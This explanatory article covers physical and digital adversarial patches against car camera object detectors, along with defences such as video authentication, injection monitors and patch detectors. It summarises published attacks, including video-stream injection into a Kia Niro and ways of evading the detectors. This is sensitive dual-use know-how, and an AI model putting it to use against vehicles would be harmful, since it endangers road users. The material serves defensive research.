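# Physical and digital adversarial patches in vehicle vision

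## What is the difference between a digital and a physical adversarial patch?

An adversarial patch is a pattern designed to make an image-recognition system err. It covers only part of the picture and may look like a sticker, a poster or a square of coloured noise. A driver still recognises a stop sign with a patch on it, but the software behind a car's camera may not detect the sign. Road signs were among the first targets researchers tried. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) used black and white stickers to make a sign classifier misread real signs.

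Adversarial patches are a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong output. Many early adversarial examples changed a whole photograph by amounts too small to notice. A patch changes only a small area, but the change can be as visible as the attacker likes. In the version that *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) studies, the attacker can place one square of limited size anywhere in the image and set its pixels to any values. The same paper notes that stickers on real road signs are common and that people rarely hurry to remove them.

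An adversarial patch is digital if it is added after the camera forms the image, and physical if it is introduced earlier. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for attacks, where a digital attack changes the image's pixels and a physical attack changes the objects in front of the camera or interferes with the imaging itself.

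### From the road to the brakes

When a car approaches a stop sign, light from the sign passes through the camera's lens onto an image sensor, a grid of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements under a mosaic of colour filters. A readout circuit turns the signal from each element into a number, which makes the image digital. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), describes the next steps. The sensor chip makes some first corrections and streams the numbers over a data link to the vehicle's computer. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, adjusts tone, removes noise and often rescales or compresses the result. The order of the steps varies from car to car because manufacturers divide the work between components differently.

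The finished frame goes to an object detector, a model that finds objects in an image and gives each a box, a class and a confidence score. For a stop sign, the output might be a box around the sign, the label "stop sign" and a confidence of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software normally ignores boxes with confidence below a set threshold, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign only has to lower its confidence below that threshold.

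A camera delivers many frames a second, and a tracker links the detections from one frame to the next. The car therefore keeps track of a sign that goes undetected for a frame or two, which makes the tracker a real obstacle for attackers. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving AI, cites an estimate that a success rate of up to 98% against the detector alone may still not be enough to disturb the tracker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign until the car has passed it, whereas ordinary tracking typically drops it within three seconds.

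The planner comes last. It uses the tracked objects and predictions of how other road users will move to decide whether the car should brake. Some newer systems combine several of these stages into one model that goes from images to a driving path, but a patch still has to enter through the same lens or data link.

### Where each patch gets in, and what that takes

An attacker puts a physical patch on the surface of the sign, so the lens and every later stage process it as part of the scene. A digital patch is added to the image data after the readout circuit, either on the data link, in the image signal processor, or in the memory of the computer that runs the detector.

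Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, built a digital attack and tried it on a Kia Niro test vehicle. The attacker breaks into one of the car's more exposed electronic control units (the small computers that run its functions) and from there reaches the internal network that carries the camera's video, without touching the car or placing anything beside the road. The tool could replace a whole frame, a horizontal stripe, or only a small region. When it inserted a stop sign into a small region, an object detector found the sign. Peri and Wool assume that no cryptography protects the link. They estimate that to stop a real car, the false sign would have to appear in at least 52 frames in a row, or about 2.6 seconds of video.

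The injected picture was an ordinary stop sign with no adversarial pattern. An attacker who can write pixels at will has little need for one, because a plain picture of a stop sign makes the car see a stop sign, and a copied piece of background pasted over a real sign should hide it. A digital *adversarial* patch, in the strict sense, is therefore a slightly odd way to attack a car, and much of the threat on the data link is plain forgery.

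The hard part of a digital attack is getting access to the vehicle's system. Kühr and colleagues describe one attack on the physical connection between camera and computer that requires custom-built hardware, several experts and access within about ten centimetres. Attacks on the software further along often require first breaking in through another component.

A physical attacker needs none of this. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists line of sight as the only access that an attack on a camera requires, and rates the necessary capability as low, with a printed patch as its example. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, 63% of attacks altered the vehicle's physical surroundings and only 11% assumed access to its internals.

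Even though the scene is easy to access, attacking through it can still be difficult. Kühr and colleagues scored published attacks under ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, and rated all the printed images, stickers and 3D-printed objects placed in the scene as low or medium risk. Nearly all of these attacks required knowledge of the target model, special equipment or both. Among attacks on the scene, those rated high risk used lasers, projectors or blinding lights.

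A physical attacker also cannot control individual pixels. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) explains that a digital attacker can change any pixel by any amount, while a physical attacker can only place something in the camera's view and so needs larger, more visible changes. The pattern must also work despite the effects of printing, camera capture, changes in viewpoint, distance and light, and sensor noise (*AdvScene*, 2026).

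A physical attack usually requires access only to the roadside, but there are exceptions. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) hides a chosen class of object with a see-through sticker on the camera's lens. This attack is physical because it acts before the sensor, but the attacker needs access to the car, for instance through the supply chain.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

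Wang and colleagues divide attacks on sign readers by their goal. A hiding attack keeps the system from detecting a real object, as when a sticker on a stop sign makes the car miss the sign. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that is not there, as when it reads a poster on a fence as a speed limit sign. Either type of attack can be physical or digital. The forged sign in the Kia was a digital appearing attack.

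What the attacker knows matters as much as the goal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and training data. On the road, this attacker would have the sign reader's actual model and could compute how each pixel changes its score. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* justified its own white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of the model from a car. If the attacker also knows which defence the patch must get past, and designs the patch accordingly, the attack is adaptive.

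In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally. They might buy the car, drive it past altered signs and watch what the dashboard displays. More often they rely on transfer, which means that a pattern made for one model also works on another. The attacker designs a sticker against a detector that anyone can download and hopes that it also works on the car. Wang and colleagues treat this as the most realistic threat to commercial sign readers, since manufacturers keep their models closed. Patches do transfer between research models. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches optimised on two detectors also degraded detectors that were not used in the design. But a black-box attacker is in a weaker position than a white-box attacker, who has the model itself. Two thirds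 of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed were white-box, and 9% were black-box.

### Why a small region can sway a whole detection

A sticker covering a fraction of a sign can outweigh the rest of it. For each candidate box, a detector combines evidence from many learned features, usually drawing on an area that extends beyond the object's edges. Ordinary surfaces push those features moderately and in various directions, while the pixels of an optimised patch are selected to push in the same direction. A possible explanation from NIST is that models rely on "non-robust features", regularities in images that do not match human perception, and a patch can supply these in concentrated form. The patch need not touch its target. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, inserted strips around a car in overhead images and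 cut the detector's objectness score (its estimate that a box holds any object) by 85.5% on average. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes a working patch as one that produces false detections inside itself and suppresses detection of the objects next to it. Detectors are still harder to fool than models that only label a whole picture because, as NIST notes, the attack has to succeed in many boxes of different sizes.

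### Two things that papers call "digital"

Woo and Lee call that result for their strips "digital", but nobody broke into a system to get it. The researchers used software to insert the pattern into test images, as a stand-in for a patch they would later print. This research method has little in common with the attack on the Kia's video stream, which is also called "digital".

Digital and physical patches overlap because every printed patch begins as a file. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) breaks a physical attack into three stages: generating the pattern in digital space, turning it into a physical object, and capturing that object with a sensor. The natural first test is to paste the file into photographs. Researchers call the outcome of this test the digital result and the outcome of the later test with a real object the physical result.

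*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested the same patch digitally and physically on YOLOv3, a widely used detector. YOLOv3 recognised a clean stop sign with a confidence of 1.00. Confidence fell to 0.82 when the patch was pasted into the image, but only to 0.99 when the patch was printed, stuck on the sign and photographed from half a metre away. The digital test was a forecast of how the printed patch would perform, and it overestimated the patch's effect. Neither test involved an attack on a car's data, so the results don't show that digital attacks are dangerous to cars and physical ones are not.

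Tests with digitally pasted patches can also rank attacks wrongly. Woo and Lee's strips around the car worked better than a patch on its roof when pasted, but worse when printed. More careful pasting helps somewhat. *REAP* (2022) fits patches to photographs of more than 14,000 real traffic signs, matching the angle and lighting of each, and found that success in simpler simulations does not predict how well an attack works under these more realistic conditions.

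The same confusion affects defences. A report that a system catches digital patches could mean that it detects when an intruder has tampered with the video stream, or that it recognises patterns pasted into test images. A system might do either one without the other.

### The argument in two versions

Two kinds of defence correspond to those two meanings. An integrity check tests whether image data was changed between the camera and the computer that uses it. A patch detector looks for adversarial patches in the image itself and flags or removes them. The strength of the argument that physical changes remain a threat even where digital patches are caught depends on which defence catches them.

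Checking that image data has not been altered since it left the camera cannot rule out a physical change. If a sticker was on the sign when the camera photographed it, the data can arrive exactly as the camera sent it and still show the sticker. This follows from the order of the stages in the pipeline and needs no experiment to support it.

The pipeline does not guarantee the strong version of the claim, that physical patches also escape detectors that inspect image content. A printed patch ends up as pixels in the frame, where a patch detector can examine it just as it would a pasted one. Whether the printed patch escapes detection depends on how printing, distance and light have changed the pattern, what the detector learned to look for, and whether the attacker designed the patch to evade that detector. The weak version does not imply the strong one, which only experiments with printed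 patches can settle.

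## How can a digital patch be detected?

Integrity checks test whether image data was altered between the camera and the driving computer. They work the same way whether an intruder inserts an adversarial patch or an ordinary forged stop sign, whereas patch detectors search only for the adversarial pattern.

### Authenticating the video

Message authentication is the most direct protection for the route between the camera and the computer. The two share a secret key. For each message, the camera calculates a short code from the data and the key and sends it with the data. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the two codes differ. An intruder who changes even one pixel without knowing the key cannot produce the matching code. A counter or timestamp inside the message stops the intruder from replaying an old frame with its valid code.

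The car industry already has a way to authenticate data on a car's internal networks. Peri and Wool, who injected false stop signs into a Kia's video stream, point to Secure Onboard Communication, a part of the AUTOSAR standard for vehicle software that provides both authentication and replay protection. For camera video, they suggest an authenticated channel such as TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. They call this a more comprehensive defence than the checks they built, but significantly more complex.

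Authentication can detect only changes made between the component that attaches the code and the component that checks it. An attacker who controls the camera's software can attach a valid code to an altered frame, and one who has broken into the driving computer can alter the frame after the check. The image signal processor legitimately changes nearly every pixel, so a code from the sensor no longer matches the processed image. The car has to check that code before processing or have the processor attach a new one.

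### Looking for traces of an intruder

Peri and Wool also tested how well a monitor could detect an injection from the video stream alone, without cryptography. Their camera used GigE Vision, a standard for sending video over Ethernet. For each frame of 1936 × 1216 pixels, the camera sent a leading packet with the frame's size, number and timestamp, followed by 263 packets of pixel data. The standard does not require the receiver to check that frame numbers rise in sequence, and the camera maker's default software does not check this.

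The attack tool replaced a whole frame by pausing the camera and sending a prepared picture. It replaced a horizontal stripe by leaving the camera running and getting forged packets to the computer before the genuine ones. It replaced only a small region in the same way, using a stripe copied from the previous real frame with a stop sign added, so everything around the sign looked right.

Against this tool, Peri and Wool built seven detectors. Four of them read the information that travels with each frame:

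- whether the image size and colour format stay constant
- whether the frame numbers follow on from each other
- whether the timestamps advance at the camera's frame rate
- whether the timestamps keep pace with an external clock

The other three compare consecutive frames, which should differ a little, but not a lot, when a car is moving. One raises an alarm if two frames are nearly identical, and another if the mix of colours jumps. The third uses optical flow to track corner points from frame to frame, and raises an alarm if too many of them have no good match.

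In a demonstration, this set of detectors caught a basic attacker who repeated one still picture of a stop sign, with the correct image size and rising frame numbers but the wrong timestamps. The detector for identical frames raised an alarm for the whole attack, and the clock comparison detected the wrong timestamps. The frame-number detector was less useful because it missed the start of the attack and gave a false alarm when the network lost a packet.

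Peri and Wool then measured error rates for the colour and optical-flow detectors. They used 10,000 pairs of consecutive frames from the Kia, filmed in spring daylight around their university, and 100,000 pairs from BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos with more varied scenes and lighting. They tested each pair twice, once as recorded and once with a stop sign or red light injected into the second frame.

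Both detectors worked well against whole-frame injection. On the Kia footage, the colour detector separated frames with a false stop sign from genuine ones without error. A false red light was harder to detect, and the share of missed attacks fell below 1% only when the false-alarm rate rose above 5%. That rate is per pair of frames, so at 20 frames a second it would mean about one false alarm per second.

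Smaller injections were much harder to detect. With a stripe covering about a tenth of the frame, optical flow performed very poorly, while the colour detector still worked acceptably. With a small region, both did no better than guessing on BDD100K. The colour detector could still detect injected stop signs on the Kia footage, though less accurately than stripes. The adversaries who escaped detection were therefore those who changed little of a real frame, as a digital adversarial patch does, and listened to the stream to copy its numbering and timing.

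Heavy computation may be another sign of a digital attack. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran attacks on two small research vehicles. Processing time rose sharply and the frame rate fell when the attacker optimised a new disturbance for each frame on the vehicle's own computer, but both stayed near normal when the attacker only corrupted or replaced the camera stream. A patch prepared in advance needs no such optimisation, so monitoring the computer's load would probably miss it.

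### Varying the width of the frame

Peri and Wool got better results by making the stream unpredictable. For each frame, their monitor sends the camera a command that changes the frame width by a few pixels at random, then checks that the frame arrives with the requested width. Using b random bits per frame gives 2ᵇ possible widths, spaced two pixels apart. Three bits give eight widths, from 1936 down to 1922 pixels.

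An attacker who always sends whole frames of one width will often send the wrong width. The camera sometimes applies a request one frame late, so the monitor accepts either of the last two requested widths. With b bits, the chance of catching a single false frame is then (1 − 1/2ᵇ)², or about 77% for three bits. In road tests that produced almost an hour and a half of video, the measured detection rate with three bits was between 69% and 75%.

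Stripes and small regions do not trigger an alarm, because the frame's declared width stays correct. However, the packets carry the pixels row after row, so if the attacker prepared them for a different row length, each row starts in the wrong place. The sign then smears diagonally and its colours shift, so that a red sign can turn green. In the tests, the object detector, MobileNet, usually failed to recognise signs distorted in this way. An adversarial pattern would probably also lose its effect, but the tests used only ordinary signs.

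With three bits, the longest run of successful injections, scaled to 20 frames a second, lasted 0.2 seconds for whole frames and 0.15 seconds for stripes and small regions. An attacker would need 2.6 seconds to stop a car. Peri and Wool calculated that with a single random bit, an attacker would take about 15 million years on average to guess correctly for that long. However, they acknowledge that an attacker who can read the width requests on the camera's control channel could defeat the defence without guessing, by keeping a prepared version for every width.

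### Scoring abrupt changes and disorder

The simplest patch detectors look for coloured noise, which many adversarial patches resemble. The invented example below shows how a program can measure this noise. Each block has 16 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Plain part of a sign | Part of a patch |
|---|---|
| 120, 120, 121, 121 | 20, 230, 60, 200 |
| 120, 120, 121, 121 | 240, 10, 180, 90 |
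| 120, 120, 121, 121 | 50, 210, 30, 250 |
| 120, 120, 121, 121 | 220, 70, 160, 0 |

The gradient at a pixel measures how abruptly brightness changes there. If dx is the difference from the pixel on the right and dy the difference from the pixel below, the gradient is √(dx² + dy²). For the top left pixel of the patch, dx is 210 and dy is 220, which gives 304. The average gradient over the nine pixels that have both neighbours is about 247 in the patch and 0.3 in the plain block. If the gradients in the whole image range from 0 to 340, dividing the averages by 340 gives scores of 0.73 and 0.001.

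*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) uses this score to defend against patches. The method averages the scores over overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels and selects the blocks with an average above 0.1. It then multiplies the brightness of each pixel in those blocks by 1 − 2.3g, where g is the pixel's score, and sets any negative result to zero. This would turn all nine scored pixels in the example patch black and leave the plain block unchanged.

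The blocks are large enough that an ordinary edge doesn't push their average score over the threshold. Where the outline of a letter makes the brightness jump by 200, the score along the edge is 0.59. But a straight vertical edge takes up only one column in 15, so the average for the block is about 0.04, well below the threshold.

Naseer and colleagues tested the smoothing method on Inception v3, a model that labels whole pictures. A patch covering about 2% of the image cut the model's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and smoothing raised it back to 70.9%. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on images without a patch to 71.1%.

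Another score is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values are. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels with a given brightness value and the sum covers every value that occurs. The plain block has two brightness values with eight pixels each, so its entropy is 1 bit. The patch has 16 different values, so its entropy is 4 bits, the highest possible for 16 pixels.

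In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial patches had at least about 30% more entropy on average than samples of natural images. Their method slides a window across the picture and maps the entropy at each position. It keeps areas whose entropy exceeds the average for clean images by a multiple of the standard deviation for those images. The multiple depends on the current picture, since a busy street has more entropy than a clear sky. Jedi then discards scattered fragments, which usually come from natural edges. A small neural network (an autoencoder) trained on patch shapes completes the remaining fragments into a full outline. Finally, Jedi fills the outlined area with values from the surrounding pixels.

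This repairs the picture but does not show that an attack took place. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version that runs the protected model on both the original and the repaired picture and reports an attack if the outputs differ.

Jedi located between 87% and 93% of patches in three tests, counting a patch as located if the predicted and true areas overlapped by more than half of their combined area. It located only 39% of naturalistic patches, which imitate ordinary pictures, in outdoor photographs of pedestrians, while gradient smoothing located 73%. Tarchoun and colleagues also designed patches with limited entropy to evade Jedi. Some did, but their success against an image classifier fell from 64% to 8%. This suggests that an effective patch may need high entropy, though Tarchoun and colleagues say proving it would take further theoretical work.

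### Learning from examples of patches

A defender can train a model on pictures that contain patches instead of choosing a score by hand. *Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) trains a segmentation network, which gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. The training starts with 55,000 attacked images for each dataset and continues with patches designed to fool the segmentation network itself. SAC marks every pixel with a probability above 0.5 as part of a patch.

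An attacker may still leave holes in the marked area, so SAC adds a step called shape completion. It assumes that the patch is a square of one of several known sizes. The algorithm compares the marked area with every possible square and blacks out each square that differs from it by no more than a set fraction of the square's area. If the marked area was close enough to the true patch, the true square must be among those blacked out, so the whole patch disappears. Otherwise, full removal is not guaranteed. For patches of other shapes, SAC also blacks out the pixels it originally marked, without the same guarantee.

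Liu and colleagues measured the effect with average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds objects. On COCO, a standard collection of photographs, patches of 100 × 100 pixels lowered the average AP across object classes from 49.0 to 14.4. SAC restored it to 45.0. When the attacker designed the patch against SAC as well as the object detector, the score was still 44.0. Most of this resistance came from training the network on attacks against itself. With neither that training nor shape completion, the score was 18.7.

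To detect naturalistic patches, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, trained the object detector YOLOv5 to find a single class, "patch". They assume that the harmful part of a patch lies mainly in its high frequencies, meaning fine detail and abrupt changes, even when the patch looks like a dog or a cartoon. During training, the model also receives a sharpened copy of each image and is penalized if its internal features for the two versions differ, which pushes it to rely on the fine detail. In use, NAPGuard first blurs regions with strong smooth content so that the fine detail elsewhere stands out more.

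NAPGuard detected naturalistic patches pasted onto photographs with an AP of 91.0. The same detector without the special training and blurring scored 52.1, gradient smoothing scored about 5, and SAC scored 0. The comparison puts SAC at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues trained NAPGuard on their own collection of patches but left SAC with its original training. They could not retrain SAC on that collection because it lacked the pixel-level outlines that SAC needs.

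### Learning what clean images look like

A detector trained on known patches may miss a new kind. DIFFender and NutNet instead model clean images and look for regions that do not fit.

*DIFFender* (2023) uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. The method adds noise to the camera image and has the model remove it. The model reconstructs ordinary scenery fairly well, but an adversarial patch is unlike anything in its training images, so its reconstruction of that area is unstable. The resulting differences reveal the patch's location. The extended version of the work, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), shows that the patch survives if too little noise is added, while too much damages the structure of the whole scene. DIFFender therefore locates the patch first and then fills only that area with plausible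 scenery, using tuned text prompts to guide the model.

NutNet, which Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, applies the same idea with a much lighter model. An autoencoder trained on clean images compresses parts of the picture and reconstructs them. NutNet treats poorly reconstructed areas as possible patches and masks them before the picture reaches the object detector. Lin, Zhao and colleagues designed it to stop both hiding and appearing attacks in real time.

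A defence needs to be fast because a camera running at 20 frames a second delivers a new picture every 50 milliseconds. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, and DIFFender took about 12 seconds.

### What detection depends on

Checks on the data's route can detect a patch only if it is digital and was added within the stretch they cover. Authentication also depends on the attacker not having the key, and anomaly detection depends on the attacker being unable to imitate normal traffic. Patch detectors can be used on both physical and digital patches, but they depend on the pattern differing from ordinary scenery in the way they measure, whether through abrupt changes, high entropy, resemblance to known patches or a poor fit with clean images.

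Whether even a digital patch can be detected depends partly on what the attacker knows. Naseer and colleagues found that gradient smoothing resisted an adaptive attack on an image classifier far better than the other filters they tried. Liu and colleagues later got a much worse result with an object detector. Against patches of 100 × 100 pixels on COCO, smoothing raised the detector's score from 14.4 to 35.2 when the attacker ignored the defence, but only to 15.9 when the attacker took it into account.

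Detection accuracy also depends on the kind of image. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested NAPGuard on five datasets. Its AP was 99.5 on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs like those it had trained on, but between 43 and 58 on the other four, which include high-resolution images. NAPGuard often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch.

Message authentication does not have these weaknesses. Redesigning the pattern or choosing a different scene does not help an intruder who lacks the key, because the authentication code depends on the exact data, not on how the image looks.

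## Why does detecting digital patches leave physical changes open?

The argument that an integrity check cannot stop a sticker on a sign is short enough to write out in full:

1. An integrity check accepts a frame if the frame matches what the sensor recorded.
2. A camera pointed at a sign with a sticker on it records the sign and the sticker.
3. The frame showing the sticker therefore matches what the sensor recorded, and the check accepts it.

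Let s be the scene and C(s) the data the sensor produces from it. If someone puts a patch on the sign, the scene becomes s′ and the sensor produces C(s′). The camera computes the authentication code from C(s′), so the code still matches the data. As long as nobody alters the data in transit, the result is "accept" for every possible scene, so it gives no information about what was in front of the lens.

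### The limits of an authentic frame

Industry standards set the same boundary. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, a set of specifications for the camera connection most common in cars, describes its protection as "silicon to silicon", from the sensor chip to the processor chip. That protection begins after light from the road has reached the sensor.

Regulation is pushing carmakers towards such checks. The United Nations' vehicle cybersecurity regulation, R155, has been binding for vehicles sold in 64 countries since July 2024, and its list of vulnerabilities includes "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor". Read literally, that could include a sticker on a sign. But *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements* (Hawkes and Wietfeldt, 2024) recommends measures such as verified sensor data, authenticated components and encryption, none of which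 protects the scene in front of the lens.

Photography has a similar problem. C2PA (2025), an industry coalition, publishes a standard for signed records of where a picture came from and how people edited it. The coalition stresses that a valid record shows the recorded information has not been tampered with, but not whether it is true, so a photograph of a staged scene can have a valid record.

Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025) note in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* that sensors offer few opportunities for authentication further upstream, since the light reflected from a sign carries no cryptographic key. A road authority could have signs broadcast digital messages for the car to compare with the camera image, but the car would then be authenticating the message, not the image. Kühr and colleagues call the security benefit of such signals underexplored, and they found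 no research devoted purely to defences in the physical world.

### What follows from the argument, and what does not

The three steps prove the weak version of the claim, that a working integrity check does not stop physical attacks. Better cryptography would not stop them either.

The three steps do not prove the strong version, that physical patches also escape detectors that inspect the image. All three would still be true of a car with an ideal detector that flags every adversarial sticker it photographs, yet no physical patch would escape that detector. The strong version needs a further premise, that detectors able to find digital patches miss printed ones. That premise could be true or false, since a pattern bold enough to survive printing may also be easier to detect.

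The steps also do not prove that anyone is in danger. If a car's sign reader worked correctly with any sticker on the sign, the integrity check would still accept every physically altered scene, but accepting them wouldn't matter.

### Access, reach and clutter

People who make this argument often add that a physical attacker needs no access to the vehicle. This is true by definition of any patch placed in the scene, but whether it makes the attack easier is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the attacker. Peri and Wool considered the network attack easier for a thief who wants to bring a particular car safely to a halt, because an outside attack requires placing specialised equipment at planned points along the car's route. A printed sticker is hardly specialised equipment, but the thief would still have to know where the car was going. Kühr and colleagues found that attacks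 on the later, software stages generally have a greater impact, so some attackers may also accept the difficulty of gaining access to the vehicle.

Another reason is that one object can affect every passing car. A sign reflects light towards every camera that passes it, but how many of those cars misread it has to be tested, because a pattern made for one model may fail on another. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a patch as continuously active once in place, so it may affect any autonomous vehicle that observes it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, rates the knock-on effect of altered road markings and signs as low, because the change is local and may affect only the cars that pass it. These assessments are compatible because a patch can reach many cars, but only in one place. A digital attack can follow a car anywhere, though it needs a separate break-in for each one. Peri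 and Wool point out that vehicles of the same model may share the camera settings an attacker has to imitate.

The remaining reason is that roads are full of harmless stickers, advertisements and graffiti. Iowa State University's advice on sign vandalism lists paint, stickers and posters among the most common kinds, and cites a US government figure of more than $50 million a year for repairing or replacing vandalised signs. Immaneni and colleagues found that about 2.3% of the road signs inspected each year were damaged enough to need replacing. That figure covers all kinds of damage, but probably excludes small stickers on readable signs.

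Visual clutter doesn't affect an integrity check, but a patch detector has to distinguish the rare adversarial pattern from harmless ones.

### How often would a patch detector be wrong?

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames. One camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 frames an hour, so on a road without adversarial patches the detector would raise 108 false alarms every hour, or nearly two a minute.

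The next calculation counts objects instead of frames. Suppose that one roadside object in a million is adversarial, and that the detector gives one verdict on each object. It flags 99% of adversarial objects (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Among a million objects, it will on average raise 0.99 alarms for the one real patch and about 1,000 for the 999,999 harmless objects. Only about one alarm in a thousand is right. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

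P(patch | alarm) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, b is the share of objects that are adversarial (the base rate) and f is the false-positive rate.

The base rate of one in a million is hypothetical. If adversarial objects were a hundred times more common, at one in ten thousand, about 9% of the alarms would be correct.

People tend to overlook the base rate and assume that an alarm from a 99% sensitive detector is probably correct. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this point to software that looks for computer break-ins and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. It is the limiting factor here too, because raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are correct, while cutting the false-positive rate to one in a million would raise that share to about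 half.

A car can combine several frames before acting, which can change these numbers greatly. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring two flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms from 108 an hour to about one every nine hours, and requiring three would reduce them to about one every 9,300 hours. For the roadside objects, requiring alarms on two independent looks would make about 49% of alarms correct, and requiring three would make 99.9% correct.

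But errors in neighbouring frames are correlated, because a poster that looks like a patch in one frame looks almost the same a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose that each wrongly flagged object stays in view for two seconds and the detector flags it in all 60 frames. The 108 false alarms then come from about two objects an hour, and requiring three flagged frames in a row removes neither. In this extreme case, the share of correct alarms also stays at one in a thousand.

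Real detectors presumably fall somewhere in between. Frames taken further apart should help more, because the distance and angle change, though a real patch may also be harder to recognise in some of them. Peri and Wool could reasonably treat each injected frame as an independent trial when they calculated how long their random frame widths would hold off an attacker, because the defender picks a new width for every frame. That reasoning doesn't extend to a physical poster, which stays the same from frame to frame.

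The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. Logging the alarm does almost no harm, while sudden braking can cause a collision. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to disable or ignore a system, according to University of Texas lecture notes on intrusion detection. A car that reacts cautiously to every alarm also gives an attacker a new target. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites earlier work in which apparently harmless physical conditions could make a conservative planner stop persistently. If a car stops whenever it suspects a patch, an attacker might only need a poster that triggers the patch detector.

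### Finding the patch does not restore the sign

When a detector marks the exact outline of a patch on a sign, many defences then black out the area or fill it with plausible scenery. This removes the pattern that misled the model, but it does not recover the part of the sign that the patch covers.

If an opaque sticker covers the first digit on each of two speed limit signs, one for 30 and one for 80, the camera gets the same picture from both. No algorithm can work out from that picture alone which sign it shows, and a digit filled in by an image generator would be a guess. This logical limit applies however well the detector works.

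How much blacking out a patch affects recognition depends on what the patch covers. A stop sign with a small blacked-out square is still red and octagonal, and the sign reader may recognise it. A patch placed beside its target covers none of it, so removing the patch may be enough. Symbols are more easily obscured, and ENISA notes that sign recognition gets worse when obstacles or stickers partly cover them. A black rectangle added by a defence is likely to cause the same problem.

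Masking counters an appearing attack more fully, because the pattern doesn't cover a real sign. But if the detector mistakes a genuine stop sign for a patch and blacks it out, the car misses the sign just as it would in a hiding attack.

An alarm is still useful when the sign is unreadable, because the car can respond to the unreliable part of its view by slowing down or consulting a map. But the car needs information from outside the covered part of the picture.

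### The objection from ordinary vandalism

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept that anyone can alter a road sign, but question why an attacker would use an adversarial pattern to do it. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

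They mainly criticized research on changes too small to notice, but they made the same point about the conspicuous stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, which still took much more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign.

They also argue that self-driving cars have to cope with such failures anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions are missing a sign, and detectors miss some normal signs. Some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. If the car's control system handles a missing stop sign safely, it should also handle one hidden by a patch.

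The objection that adversarial patterns may be an unimportant part of the physical threat is strong for attacks that hide signs. It doesn't contradict the argument about integrity checks, because a bag over a sign passes the check just as a sticker does.

The car's memory strengthens this argument. Wang and colleagues point out that if a car remembers a sign until passing it, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are ten such moments and that they are independent. A hiding patch that works 90% of the time succeeds at all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, whereas a sign lying in a ditch is missing at all ten. An appearing patch that works only 20% of the time succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

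Appearing attacks are therefore the more natural reply to the objection. Knocking over a sign cannot make a car detect a new one, and a car that copes with missing signs may still act on a false one. Gilmer and colleagues could answer that an attacker can put up an ordinary counterfeit sign, but people would see the counterfeit too. An adversarial pattern has an advantage over a counterfeit if the car detects a sign where people see only a poster or a meaningless design.

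The other reply is that drivers have much less reason to report a real stop sign with a sticker on it, which they can still read, than one that is missing or has a bag over it. Gilmer and colleagues partly agree. They found no convincing case in which an attacker needs a change that people cannot notice, but they acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. ENISA rates altered signs and markings as anything from easy to hard to detect, and warns that people may not notice some of them before an accident.

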